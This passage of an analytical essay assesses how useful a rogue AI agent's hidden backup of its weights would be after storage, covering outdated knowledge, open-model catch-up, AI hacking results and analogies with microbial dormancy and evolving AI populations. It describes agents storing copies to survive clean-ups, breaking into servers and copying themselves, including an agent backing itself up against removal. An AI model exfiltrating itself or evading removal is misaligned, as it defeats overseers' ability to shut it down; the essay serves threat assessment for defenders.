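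Medical knowledge seems to fade more gradually. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), researchers gave models multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines and grouped the results by the year of the current guideline. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. The researchers suggest that training data refers to old guidelines far more often than to recent ones. A model's knowledge of the last year or two before its cutoff may therefore be limited from the start.

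More capable models don't necessarily go out of date more slowly. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, describes earlier experiments in which newer models did better overall but often declined faster on questions about the period after their release.

The age of a copy's knowledge also depends on when its training data ended, which is usually months before anyone uses the model. If the data ended eight months before the agent stored the file, the newest facts in it are 20 months old after a year in storage. Much of what a model knows, such as mathematics, grammar and how networks work, hardly changes in that time. But an agent trying to rent processors or find a company's servers would depend on prices, rules and addresses that do change.

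### Software that has changed

Programmers rely on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain. Between versions, the maintainers rename functions, change their behavior or remove them. They usually mark a function as deprecated first, to warn programmers to stop using it.

Models often use the old functions anyway. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study of eight Python libraries in which models used deprecated functions at a rate of 25 to 38 percent. It also reports that leading models succeeded on only 48 to 51 percent of the tasks in GitChameleon 2.0, a test that requires code for a particular version of a library. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 39.9 percent of an earlier set of 116 such problems, even with ten attempts at each.

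Models make such mistakes from the day they are released, so these percentages don't measure how much worse a model gets in storage. *RustEvo^2* (2025), a benchmark for the programming language Rust, found that models fell back on older ways of writing code even when the newer function had appeared before their training cutoff, because they had seen the older way more often. Age still makes the problem worse. The study of deprecated functions identified the recency of the training data as the main cause, and a stored model's training data is not updated.

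The mismatch can also occur when the software is older than the model expects. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) built a benchmark called VersionExec by starting with current libraries and looking for functions that were missing or behaved differently in an older version. To check that the tasks depended on the version, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 under both versions without telling it anything about them. An old model may therefore do well on a machine that still has the old software. If someone saved the whole system along with the weights, as Palisade's researchers did in their copying test, the programs on that machine would still match what the model learned. Cloud services and websites would not, because their owners would have kept updating them.

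Outdated software knowledge could also make a restarted agent easier to attack. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* studies whether the library versions that models choose are secure and can be installed. A model's training data can't include security flaws discovered after its training. The longer a copy has been in storage, the more of the versions it learned in training will have published flaws. Installing them would leave the agent's machines open to intruders, including investigators with legal authority to access them.

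### Things the weights never held

A restarted copy lacks some things, such as the agent's notes and plans, whether it was stored for a day or five years.

A stored model also has no internal clock, so it can only infer the current date from its training data, and its estimate may be earlier than the day its training ended. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gives an example in which someone asked the model Nano Banana about important events in December 2024. It replied that the date was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. A copy with the same fault could be wrong about the date by more than the time it had spent in storage, and might treat long-expired passwords as valid. The harness can easily fix this by reading the computer's clock and adding the date to the prompt.

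It is much harder to find out what happened to the other copies and whether one is already running. News reports might help after a public incident like the one at Hugging Face, but there might be nothing to find after a quiet investigation.

### How much search repairs

A restarted agent with internet access can look things up, which is the main objection to treating old knowledge as a serious handicap. The objection is strong for simple facts, such as the name of a company's new director or the price of renting a processor, because the agent can find them with one search if it realises that it needs to check.

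Outdated knowledge of code is harder to repair. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports that giving models up-to-date documentation improved their success rate by up to 13.5 percent on Rust functions they had not seen in training. Even if that meant 13.5 percentage points, the same gain would raise a model that solved half of the GitChameleon tasks to only about 64 percent. The paper also notes that a model may not follow correct documentation when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

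Access to outside information helped in some cases but not in others. In *RustEvo^2*, a model that had used an older pattern switched to the new function once it was told about the change. In *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a coding assistant called Zencoder failed a task that required a standard mathematical function, although it could search the internet for the right call. The call depended on the version of the library, so the assistant had to find the documentation for that specific version.

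*GitChameleon 2.0* also describes a cruder repair, a program that replaces known deprecated functions after the model has written its code. This had high success rates in earlier tests, but somebody has to keep the list of replacements current. Coding agents also routinely run their code, read the error message and try again. That catches functions that no longer exist, but can miss those that still run and now give a different result.

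Being able to search makes an old model more useful than its training cutoff suggests. But newer models can search too, and they start with more recent knowledge and greater ability, so search doesn't help an old copy catch up with them.

### Decline relative to newer models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's page on that model. A copy of GPT-5 stored on its release day would have been 17 points behind GPT-6 Astra 13 months later.

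The file's value depends more on how it compares with open-weight models, because anyone could use one of those instead. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated for Epoch that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months.

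Four months and 8 points don't quite fit together. At 14 points a year, the leading models need almost seven months to gain 8 points:

12 × 8 ÷ 14 ≈ 6.9 months

The difference arises because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once its score is statistically indistinguishable from the closed model's, even if it is still a little lower. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable range for how long a new closed model stays ahead of every model that people can download.

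Later estimates mostly fall within or near that range. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a figure of 4.4 months from Mozilla in September 2026, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's. Sebastian Raschka, a language model engineer, used a fixed version of another index and found delays of roughly two to six months at release. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, gives 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Measuring on release day understates the usual delay, which grows until the next open model comes out. By 3 December 2026, 93 days had passed since a closed model reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score.

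The delay is longer for hacking, the skill that would probably matter most to a rogue agent. AISI found in July 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and about seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

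All of these estimates could be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests and private ones, which developers can't prepare for. It concluded that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, though some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly. Doubling Epoch's four months gives eight months, and doubling the longest estimate for hacking gives 14. A closed model might then keep some advantage for a little over a year in its strongest area.

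### A leading model after a year in storage

Suppose an agent running on GPT-5 had stored a copy of the weights on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. Nothing suggests this happened, but GPT-5 is a useful example because it was the leading model at the time and OpenAI has not published its weights. The table shows the models that became available afterwards, using Epoch's scores.

| Date | Model | Can anyone download it? | ECI score | Difference from the stored copy |
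|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | Yes | 144.8 | −5.2 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | No | 150.0 | 0 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 148.2 | −1.8 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 151.0 | +1.0 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | No | 162.5 | +12.5 |
| 15 July 2026 | Inkling-Small | Yes | 150.2 | +0.2 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Yes | 157.3 | +7.3 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No | 167 | +17 |

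Kimi K2.6 passed the stored copy after a little more than eight months, but its one-point lead is well within the margin of error. Kimi K3 was clearly ahead, and Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that its developer, Moonshot, would release the weights later in July. By the end of the year in storage, anyone looking for a capable model could have had a better one without searching for the stolen file.

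Most people who download Kimi K3 lack the hardware to run it. The model takes up about 1.56 TB, and Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 processors for serving it to users, though other software can run it on eight of the newest processors. Mozilla found that the best open model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the top of its index, and the best that runs on a single processor scored 23 points below. The effective delay is therefore longer than four months for someone with little hardware.

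This point mostly does not apply to a copy of GPT-5, because Inkling-Small scores practically the same and a compressed version of it needs only one processor with 180 GB of memory. Compression may reduce its accuracy, so that version could score slightly lower. OpenAI has not said how large GPT-5 is, but if the stored file were 1.05 TB, as in the earlier example, it would need eight such processors. At the rent assumed there, the processors would cost $32 an hour for the old copy and $4 for its free equivalent.

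The effect on the agent depends on what it wanted the copy for. If its goal was in its notes, an accomplice could give the notes to Kimi K3, which would probably pursue the goal better than the old weights. If its goal or values came from training, a public model would not have them, and only the old file could bring them back. The restarted agent would then have to compete with stronger models for whatever it needed. In the formula for the value of a copy, newer models reduce v, the worth of the restarted agent. They can also reduce a, the chance of a restart, because a stranger who finds the file has less reason to run it.

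A closed model may remain better than the free ones at a particular skill even after they match its overall score. According to Mint, Mozilla found that open models were still behind in reasoning and complex agentic work. The stored copy would lose its advantage in those areas later than the table suggests.

### Losing the lead without becoming harmless

A model's advantage depends on what models other people have, but the harm it can do depends on its own abilities and how well its targets are protected. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would be just as capable in July 2027 against a server with the same weaknesses. If the server's owner had fixed those weaknesses, the agents would have to find new ones.

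Defenders are getting better tools for finding software flaws, and each flaw they fix leaves fewer for an old model to discover. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a spike in reports of security flaws after Claude Mythos arrived, and signs that AI was finding software flaws on a large scale. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers, found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

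But a fix protects people only after they install it. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the developers published the fixes in the browser's code but before they shipped the update to users. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim had to click only once. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at the time. It worked from fixes that anyone could read, so a stored copy of similar ability might do the same with fixes published long after its training, if someone restarted it and gave it access to them.

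AISI's tests also suggest that a model well behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 almost completed the whole attack. The simulated network had no defenders responding to the intrusion, so these results may overstate what the models could do against a well-run company and are more informative about small organisations that nobody is monitoring closely.

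An old copy adds little to what criminals can do once they can download an equally capable model. AISI calls the risk of misuse from open-weight models persistent and irreversible, and recovering a backup would not reduce it. A particular copy could still be more dangerous than its score suggests if training had given it habits that public models lack, such as the message-board habit from the Hugging Face incident.

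Finding a leaked copy of a closed model matters most in the first months after the leak, because nobody can get the same abilities elsewhere. After a year, investigators could compare the model with the best freely available one on the skills that worry them. They could reasonably give the copy lower priority if it was no better and had no unusual behavior, but it should remain a high priority if it was still the best at hacking.

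## Where the comparison with dormant microbes holds and where it fails

Stored weights fall behind newer models, yet many living things spend long periods inactive and do well afterwards. Some bacteria, viruses and plants have dormant forms that survive conditions fatal to the active ones. *Principles of seed banks* (Lennon, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) reports that 90 percent or more of the bacteria and fungi in soil can be dormant, and that dormancy has evolved independently many times. If so many unrelated species have it, its benefits must often outweigh its drawbacks. But dormancy helps organisms for particular reasons, and only some of them apply to a file, so its success in nature is limited evidence that inactive copies would protect a rogue agent with little drawback.

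### Bacteria that survive antibiotics by not growing

A persister is a bacterial cell that has no resistance gene but survives an antibiotic because it is temporarily inactive. Many antibiotics attack processes a cell needs to grow, so they do little to a cell that has almost stopped growing.

*Phenotypic Plasticity, Bet-Hedging, and Androgen Independence in Prostate Cancer* describes how such a drug affects a population of genetically identical bacteria. Most of the cells die quickly, and then the killing slows down because the remaining cells are persisters. If researchers regrow the survivors without the drug, the same treatment kills most of the new population too, which wouldn't happen if the survivors were resistant mutants, because their descendants would also be resistant.

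Balaban, Merrin and colleagues (2004), in *Bacterial Persistence as a Phenotypic Switch*, followed single cells of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in devices with tiny channels. They found that persisters, the cells that survive an antibiotic, were already growing more slowly than the others before the antibiotic arrived. According to Genome Biology (2004), cells switched at random between slow and normal growth, and Balaban said her team did not know what caused the switch. Because random switching keeps a few cells inactive at all times, the population needs no warning of an antibiotic.

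Even a tiny share of persisters can be enough to restore a population. Suppose one in every 100,000 cells in a population of a billion is a persister, and an antibiotic kills all the others. The 10,000 survivors need about 17 doublings to restore the original number. At 20 minutes per doubling, that takes about five and a half hours once they start growing again.

Persisters contribute little to growth when there is no antibiotic, so a population can have too many of them. *Do microbes have a memory?* describes a model in which evolution adjusts persistence to how often antibiotics arrive and how long the gaps between treatments last. Kussell and Leibler's 2005 model covers environments that change at random. It assumes that the changes are slow, as Blath, Hermann and Slowik (2020) explain in *A branching process model for dormancy and seed banks*.

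### Viruses that bacteria copy

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. In a lytic infection, the virus multiplies inside the cell and bursts it. Some phages can also enter lysogeny, in which the virus lies dormant inside its host. *When to be temperate* explains that the viral genes become part of the bacterium's chromosome, so the bacterium copies them whenever it divides. The virus can later become active again and burst the cell, for example after the host's DNA is damaged.

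Phage lambda, which infects *E. coli*, takes about 42 minutes to burst a cell and releases about 115 new viruses. To sustain the infection, an average of at least one of the 115 must infect another cell, so each needs about a 0.9 percent chance of doing so. If bacteria are too scarce for that, infections that burst the cell die out. A dormant virus doesn't need to find a new host, and its numbers double each time its host and the host's descendants divide.

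In *The population biology of bacterial viruses*, Levin and Stewart (1984) used mathematical models to study why a virus would stay dormant in its host. They proposed that dormant viruses could last if they helped their hosts, either directly or by protecting them from infection by other viruses. They also predicted that a dormant virus could survive a period when bacteria were scarce and become active when bacteria multiplied again. However, a purely lytic virus, which never goes dormant, might still outcompete a dormant one before the bacteria become scarce.

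### Seeds that wait in the soil

A seed bank is a reserve of dormant seeds in the soil. Biologists also use the term for dormant microbes. Darwin found a seed bank when more than 500 plants came up from three tablespoons of mud from the edge of a pond. Annual plants depend on these reserves most, because a drought can kill a whole generation before it produces seeds.

In 1966, Cohen worked out how many seeds such a plant should hold back. Etheridge and de Oliveira Madeira (2026), in *How seed banks evolve in plants*, set out his model. Each year a fixed share of the seeds germinates, and a fixed share of the others dies in the soil. Every plant that comes up produces a number of new seeds that depends on the weather. The size of the seed bank is therefore multiplied each year by s(1 − g) + gY, and its growth over many years is

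long-run growth rate = average over year types of ln[s(1 − g) + gY]

where g is the share of seeds that germinates, s is the share of the remaining seeds that survives the year, and Y is the number of new seeds per plant.

The formula averages logarithms because populations grow by multiplication. If a plant's seed count is multiplied by four one year and by zero the next, the average multiplier is two, but no seeds are left.

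Suppose s is 0.9, and good years (Y = 4) and bad years (Y = 0) are equally likely. The table gives the results for different values of g.

| Share that germinates (g) | Seeds multiplied by, good year | Seeds multiplied by, bad year | Long-run growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.81 | −0.010 |
| 0.2 | 1.52 | 0.72 | 0.045 |
| 0.35 | 1.985 | 0.585 | 0.075 |
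| 0.5 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 0.049 |
| 0.6 | 2.76 | 0.36 | −0.003 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | Extinction |

To find the best g exactly, set the slope of the growth rate to zero:

3.1 ÷ (0.9 + 3.1g) = 1 ÷ (1 − g), so g = 2.2 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 0.35

The plant does best if about 35 percent of its seeds germinate each year and the rest stay dormant. A growth rate of 0.075 means the seed bank grows by almost 8 percent in a typical year. Over 20 years, half of them good and half bad, it grows about 4.5-fold.

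If every seed germinates, the average multiplier is 2, well above the 1.285 at g = 0.35. But the first bad year leaves no seeds, and the chance of ten years without a bad one is 1 in 1,024. A plant that keeps some seeds dormant has lower average growth but a smaller chance of being wiped out, a trade-off biologists call bet-hedging.

Bet-hedging helps only if conditions vary. If Y were 2 every year, the growth rate would be 0.693 if every seed germinated and 0.251 if 35 percent did. In Etheridge and de Oliveira Madeira's own model, plants with dormant seeds compete against plants without them. Dormancy was likewise a disadvantage when the population was constant or growing, but it was an advantage when the population was shrinking. Short-term swings in seed production could also favour it.

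### What a file costs compared with a seed

Cohen's calculation is about the trade-off between germinating this year and waiting, since a seed produces nothing while it waits. Blath and colleagues describe a cell's switch to dormancy as the death of an active cell and the birth of a dormant one, because the switch leaves the population with one fewer cell that can divide.

In their simplest model, dormancy can lower a population's chance of survival when conditions never change. Suppose each cell has a 60 percent chance of dividing in two and otherwise dies. A population that starts from one cell then has a 33 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. Now suppose each cell has a 54 percent chance of dividing and a 6 percent chance of becoming dormant, and nine in ten dormant cells eventually wake. The population's chance of lasting falls to about 25 percent.

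Real cells can lose a lot of reproduction by going dormant too. A *Bacillus* bacterium takes about eight hours to turn itself into a spore, a tough dormant form. Lennon and colleagues point out that under ideal conditions, a cell dividing every 20 minutes could have ten million descendants in that time.

An agent that stores its weights gives up almost nothing of this kind. Copying the file does not stop the running instance, and an hour's rent on the processors would pay for months of storage. Restarting a copy doesn't use up the file either. In Cohen's formula, s is multiplied by 1 − g because a seed that germinates is no longer in the soil. For files that multiplication disappears:

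long-run growth rate for files = average over year types of ln[s + gY]

Here, s is the share of files that survives the year, g is the share that somebody restarts, and Y is the number of new files that each restarted agent leaves by the end of the year. In a bad year, defenders remove every restarted agent before it leaves any new files. With the same numbers as before, the growth rate is 0.364 when g is 0.35, almost five times the best rate for seeds. It rises to 0.742 when g is 1, the value at which the seeds die out.

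The insurance view is therefore right that an agent gives up little by storing a copy, and it gives up less than any microbe does by staying dormant. But Cohen's main result no longer applies. There is no best share of files to hold back, because every additional restart raises the growth rate and leaves the original file in place. An agent might still limit its copies to reduce the risk of exposure, which is separate from lost growth and which Cohen's model does not include.

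### How dormant cells wake up

Living things leave dormancy in several ways. Persisters return to normal growth at random. Seeds and spores often respond to signals such as water or warmth, and some organisms use signals that predict a change, such as day length. Lennon and colleagues describe a model in which responding to signals works best if the environment changes slowly, and random switching works best if it changes at a moderate pace. They also discuss the "scout" hypothesis, in which a few cells of a dormant population wake at random. A scout may die if conditions are bad, but if they are good, it can send signals that help wake the others.

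All of these mechanisms are inside the organism. Etheridge and de Oliveira Madeira note that a seed contains every structure it needs to grow into a plant, and it can get water, light and soil where it lies. A weights file can't start itself, so g depends entirely on outside people and programs, and may be zero. If g is zero, the growth rate for files is −0.105, the same as for seeds that never germinate, and the number of copies falls by 10 percent a year.

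The copies could persist even if g were small. With the numbers above, the file count stays steady if somebody restarts about 5.3 percent of the files each year, or one in 19. This assumes that every agent restarted in a good year leaves four new files, which is generous. Still, an agent with many copies and several willing accomplices might not need frequent restarts.

An agent with one copy can't rely on that average. If its file has a 5 percent chance of being restarted each year and a 10 percent chance of being lost, the chance that anyone restarts it before it is lost is only about one in three. Microbes are so numerous that rare events happen reliably among them. Lennon and colleagues cite an estimate of 10²⁹ bacterial spores in marine sediments alone.

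A plant can produce seeds that germinate in different years, so that one drought doesn't kill them all. Biologists call this diversified bet-hedging. An agent could vary where it keeps its copies and who knows about them, but the files would still be identical.

### Who looks after the dormant form

A virus lying dormant in a bacterium survives because its host does well. The bacterium copies the viral genes along with its own, and it may benefit from carrying them if they keep other viruses out. A company storing a rogue agent's weights gets only the fee, so it has no reason to keep the file once the payments stop.

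Popular open-weight models come closer to lysogeny, because people copy them to new machines for their own purposes. But they copy only the public version, without any changes an agent has made to it.

Spores and seeds have to last without help, which they do mostly by being tough and very numerous. The nearest equivalent is a file on a disconnected disk. It needs no account or payment, but disks fail, and their owners throw them away.

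### Why a good year may not come back

A file on a working disk does not mutate, so it resembles a dormant seed, which preserves the genes of an earlier generation. A dormant virus, however, can change slightly over time because copying errors occur when its host cell divides.

The larger difference is in the conditions the dormant form returns to. Cohen assumed that good years are equally good whenever they come. According to Etheridge and de Oliveira Madeira, dormant seeds of most plants cannot skip more than a few generations, so they come up among plants much like their parents. An inactive copy of a leading AI model can lose its lead over freely available models in well under a year.

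In the formula for files, this means that Y falls. The file is unchanged, but the restarted agent finds it harder to obtain what it needs and leaves fewer new copies. Suppose somebody restarts 20 percent of the files each year. With Y at 4 in good years, the growth rate is 0.213. It falls to 0.079 if Y drops to 2, and to −0.005 if Y drops to 1.

The threats to an agent can also adapt to it. A drought doesn't make the next drought more deadly to the same seeds, but investigators who have removed an agent can close the security hole it used, warn the owners of similar machines and add its file hash to a list of known malicious files. People can also develop new antibiotics against bacteria, but that usually takes years. An agent that returns after a clean-up may face defences that people designed against it the week before.

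### Why selection keeps dormancy in microbes

Dormancy does little for most of the microbes capable of it, but evolution preserves the trait because those microbes belong to a lineage, a line of descent along which traits are inherited.

A persister is genetically identical to the active cells around it. They all carry genes that make a small share of cells become dormant. Suppose two strains of bacteria live side by side. In strain A, one cell in a thousand is dormant. Strain B has no dormant cells and grows slightly faster, so it gradually becomes more common. Then an antibiotic kills every active cell, which wipes out strain B. The few survivors of strain A multiply and fill the empty space. Nearly all of their descendants are active, but they inherit the tendency to produce a few dormant cells. Many persisters die without waking, but the trait still spreads because enough of their relatives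 survive.

This explanation requires dormancy to be hereditary, and there is good evidence that it is. Etheridge and de Oliveira Madeira write that heredity strongly influences whether seeds are dormant and for how long. Lines of wild oat vary in how long their seeds stay dormant, and some have no dormancy. *Quantitative analysis of persister fractions suggests different mechanisms of formation* reports that strains of *E. coli* collected from two sites about two metres apart near Lake Superior also differ in their share of persisters. Selection can therefore favour strains whose level of dormancy suits their surroundings.

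Nothing similar happens when a rogue agent leaves a file that nobody restarts. Suppose that one agent stores a backup and another doesn't, and that defenders remove both. Neither has any running successors, so the habit of leaving backups is no more common than before. For the habit to spread through selection, somebody has to restart the copy, the restarted agent has to multiply, and the new agents have to leave backups too. A rough condition is

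u × a × m × h > 1

where u and a are, as before, the chances that the file stays undiscovered and that someone restarts it, m is the number of agents that descend from it by the next clean-up, and h is the share of them that leave a backup. This assumes one backup per agent and clean-ups that remove every running instance.

With the earlier values of 0.7 for u and 0.2 for a, m has to exceed seven if every new agent has the habit and 14 if half of them do. An agent that can copy itself as quickly as those in Palisade's tests might reach these numbers. But it would first have to be restarted from a hidden copy, and there is no known case of that happening.

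In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) uses the phrase "persistence without descent" for AI systems that last and change without reproducing. He means large systems such as today's language models, which developers retrain and update so that improvements accumulate from version to version. He contrasts them with AI systems that would reproduce, vary and evolve as independent lineages. An inactive copy fits the phrase even more strictly, because it neither reproduces nor accumulates changes.

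The transmissible cancers Rainey discusses form real lineages. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, cancer cells have escaped the animal in which they arose and now pass from one animal to another. They have accumulated mutations and undergone natural selection over many generations. An inactive copy of an escaped model is more like a tumour sample in a hospital freezer, which may contain cells that could grow again but isn't evolving or spreading. It would become more like a transmissible cancer if restarted agents kept producing new agents outside anyone's control.

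### Habits in the weights, habits in the notes and plans

Agents can inherit a habit in more ways than bacteria can. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) list prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves) among what could pass from one AI agent to another. A habit of leaving backups would spread differently depending on which of these contains it.

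| Where the habit comes from | Which agents have it | What happens if only a weights file survives |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's original weights | Potentially every instance of the model, including the developer's own | It survives, but it did not depend on the hidden copy |
| Weights or an adapter that the agent trained | Agents that use the altered version | It survives only if the agent stored the altered version |
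| Notes or instructions | Any agent that reads and follows them, whatever its model | It is lost |
| The agent's own reasoning about its situation | Any agent that reasons the same way | It may reappear if the restarted agent faces a similar threat |

A habit in the original weights can become common even if no backup is ever restarted, as the message-board habit apparently did at OpenAI. If agents that left backups also did well on their training tasks, training could reinforce the habit of leaving them in the same way, and every later instance might have it. This would still be a kind of selection, but it would happen in the developer's training runs, and the developer could train against the habit after noticing it.

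Habits recorded in notes spread more like customs than genes, because an agent can read an unrelated agent's notes and copy what it did, even if the two use different models. This could happen very quickly, but only if the notes are available.

A persister cell inherits its tendency to go dormant from ancestors that happened to survive earlier antibiotics, and it does not foresee the next one. An agent with no such lineage could conclude that defenders are about to remove it and store a copy for the first time, if it valued what the copy would preserve. Claude Opus 4 did something similar in Anthropic's fictional scenarios. Without a lineage, there is less reason to expect natural selection to make backups common among agents, but an individual agent could still make one.

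Evolution has tested bacterial dormancy through countless real disasters, but an agent's first backup plan is untested. The agent might store the file somewhere defenders are certain to search, or fail to tell anyone where it is. Later agents could learn from such a mistake only if a record of it survived.

The two processes could also reinforce each other. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that an evolving AI system could pass on what it had learned and improve its own design, so it wouldn't have to wait for useful random mutations. A returning agent could make better copies if it knew why its predecessor's other copies had failed, but it would have to learn this from notes or news reports.

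### How near evolving AI populations are

In 2026, several researchers debated in the journal *PNAS* how close AI systems are to evolving outside human control. Most of them accept that natural selection doesn't require living cells. Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems would meet its basic conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. He sees the remaining question as how strongly selection will act.

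*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 20 April 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose the goals and control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems reproduce in open environments and those that copy themselves best become most common. The paper warns that current work on self-improving agents is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, where selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems.

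They argue that any incomplete attempt to stop an evolving system favours the variants that escape it, as incomplete antibiotic treatment favours resistant bacteria. If rogue agents formed a reproducing population, repeated clean-ups would therefore favour those with working backups. Without such a population, a clean-up would remove some agents and miss some files, but it would not have this selective effect.

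The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *PNAS* that the danger was real but further away than the paper suggested. He makes his case at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He compares today's AI systems to domesticated animals, because developers and users decide which versions to keep. His main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that Müller and colleagues had described as a step towards open-ended evolution. It keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write new versions of them, and tests the results. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have successors, and that none of the agents reproduces on its own in the outside world.

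Müller and colleagues object that developers select AI systems for mental ability, which might affect whether people can control them, whereas farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't. They add that thousands of people can copy and alter open-weight models, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry answers that breeding doesn't require a single breeder, since dogs and crops also came from countless separate decisions. He argues that this variety of aims makes it less likely that every AI system will evolve in the same dangerous direction. He also notes that chess programs have become far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control.

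In *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. They also cite the copying tests by Pan and colleagues and by Palisade as evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves, even by breaking into other machines. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but say it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. Agents that copy themselves on researchers' instructions have an ability that a lineage would need, but that doesn't mean a lineage exists.

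In a later response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers increasingly select systems whose workings they don't understand, but says breeders did the same for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. He doubts that language models have lasting goals of their own, and writes that a model nobody is using will just sit there. That is true of an inactive copy, but it is less convincing for agents that keep working for days, as those in the Hugging Face incident did.

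The incident partly supports both sides. The agents depended on OpenAI's models and hardware, and OpenAI could shut them down, so they were not reproducing independently. But OpenAI did not want the message-board habit and had not noticed it in time, which is the kind of mistake Müller and colleagues expect breeders to make. This weakens Boudry's reassurance that people are choosing the traits, though not his claim that they still control reproduction.

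The disagreement is mainly about timing and how bad the outcome would be. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects that some will eventually escape or be released on purpose. He thinks they would be very hard to eradicate completely, but that the result would probably resemble the long contest between computer viruses and security companies. Müller and colleagues argue that when the worst outcome might be the collapse of society, governments should act before the evidence is complete. They want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

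Rana and Singh, whose letter appeared in *PNAS* on 10 July, want a practical way to tell when an AI system has come close to evolving. They would check whether it can create new instances on its own, pass on changes, and produce variations. They would also check whether anything selects among the variants and whether the system has access to outside tools and computers. An inactive copy can preserve inherited material, but it does none of these things until it is running.

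They also propose that developers of powerful agents keep lineage records showing where each version's prompts, memories and adapters came from. A rogue agent wouldn't keep such records for investigators, but its files might provide some of the same information. If investigators found a running agent that had started from a hidden copy, they could check whether it had left further copies and, if so, whether its weights, its notes or a new plan had led it to do so. A second generation of hidden copies would be the first real evidence that the habit was inherited.
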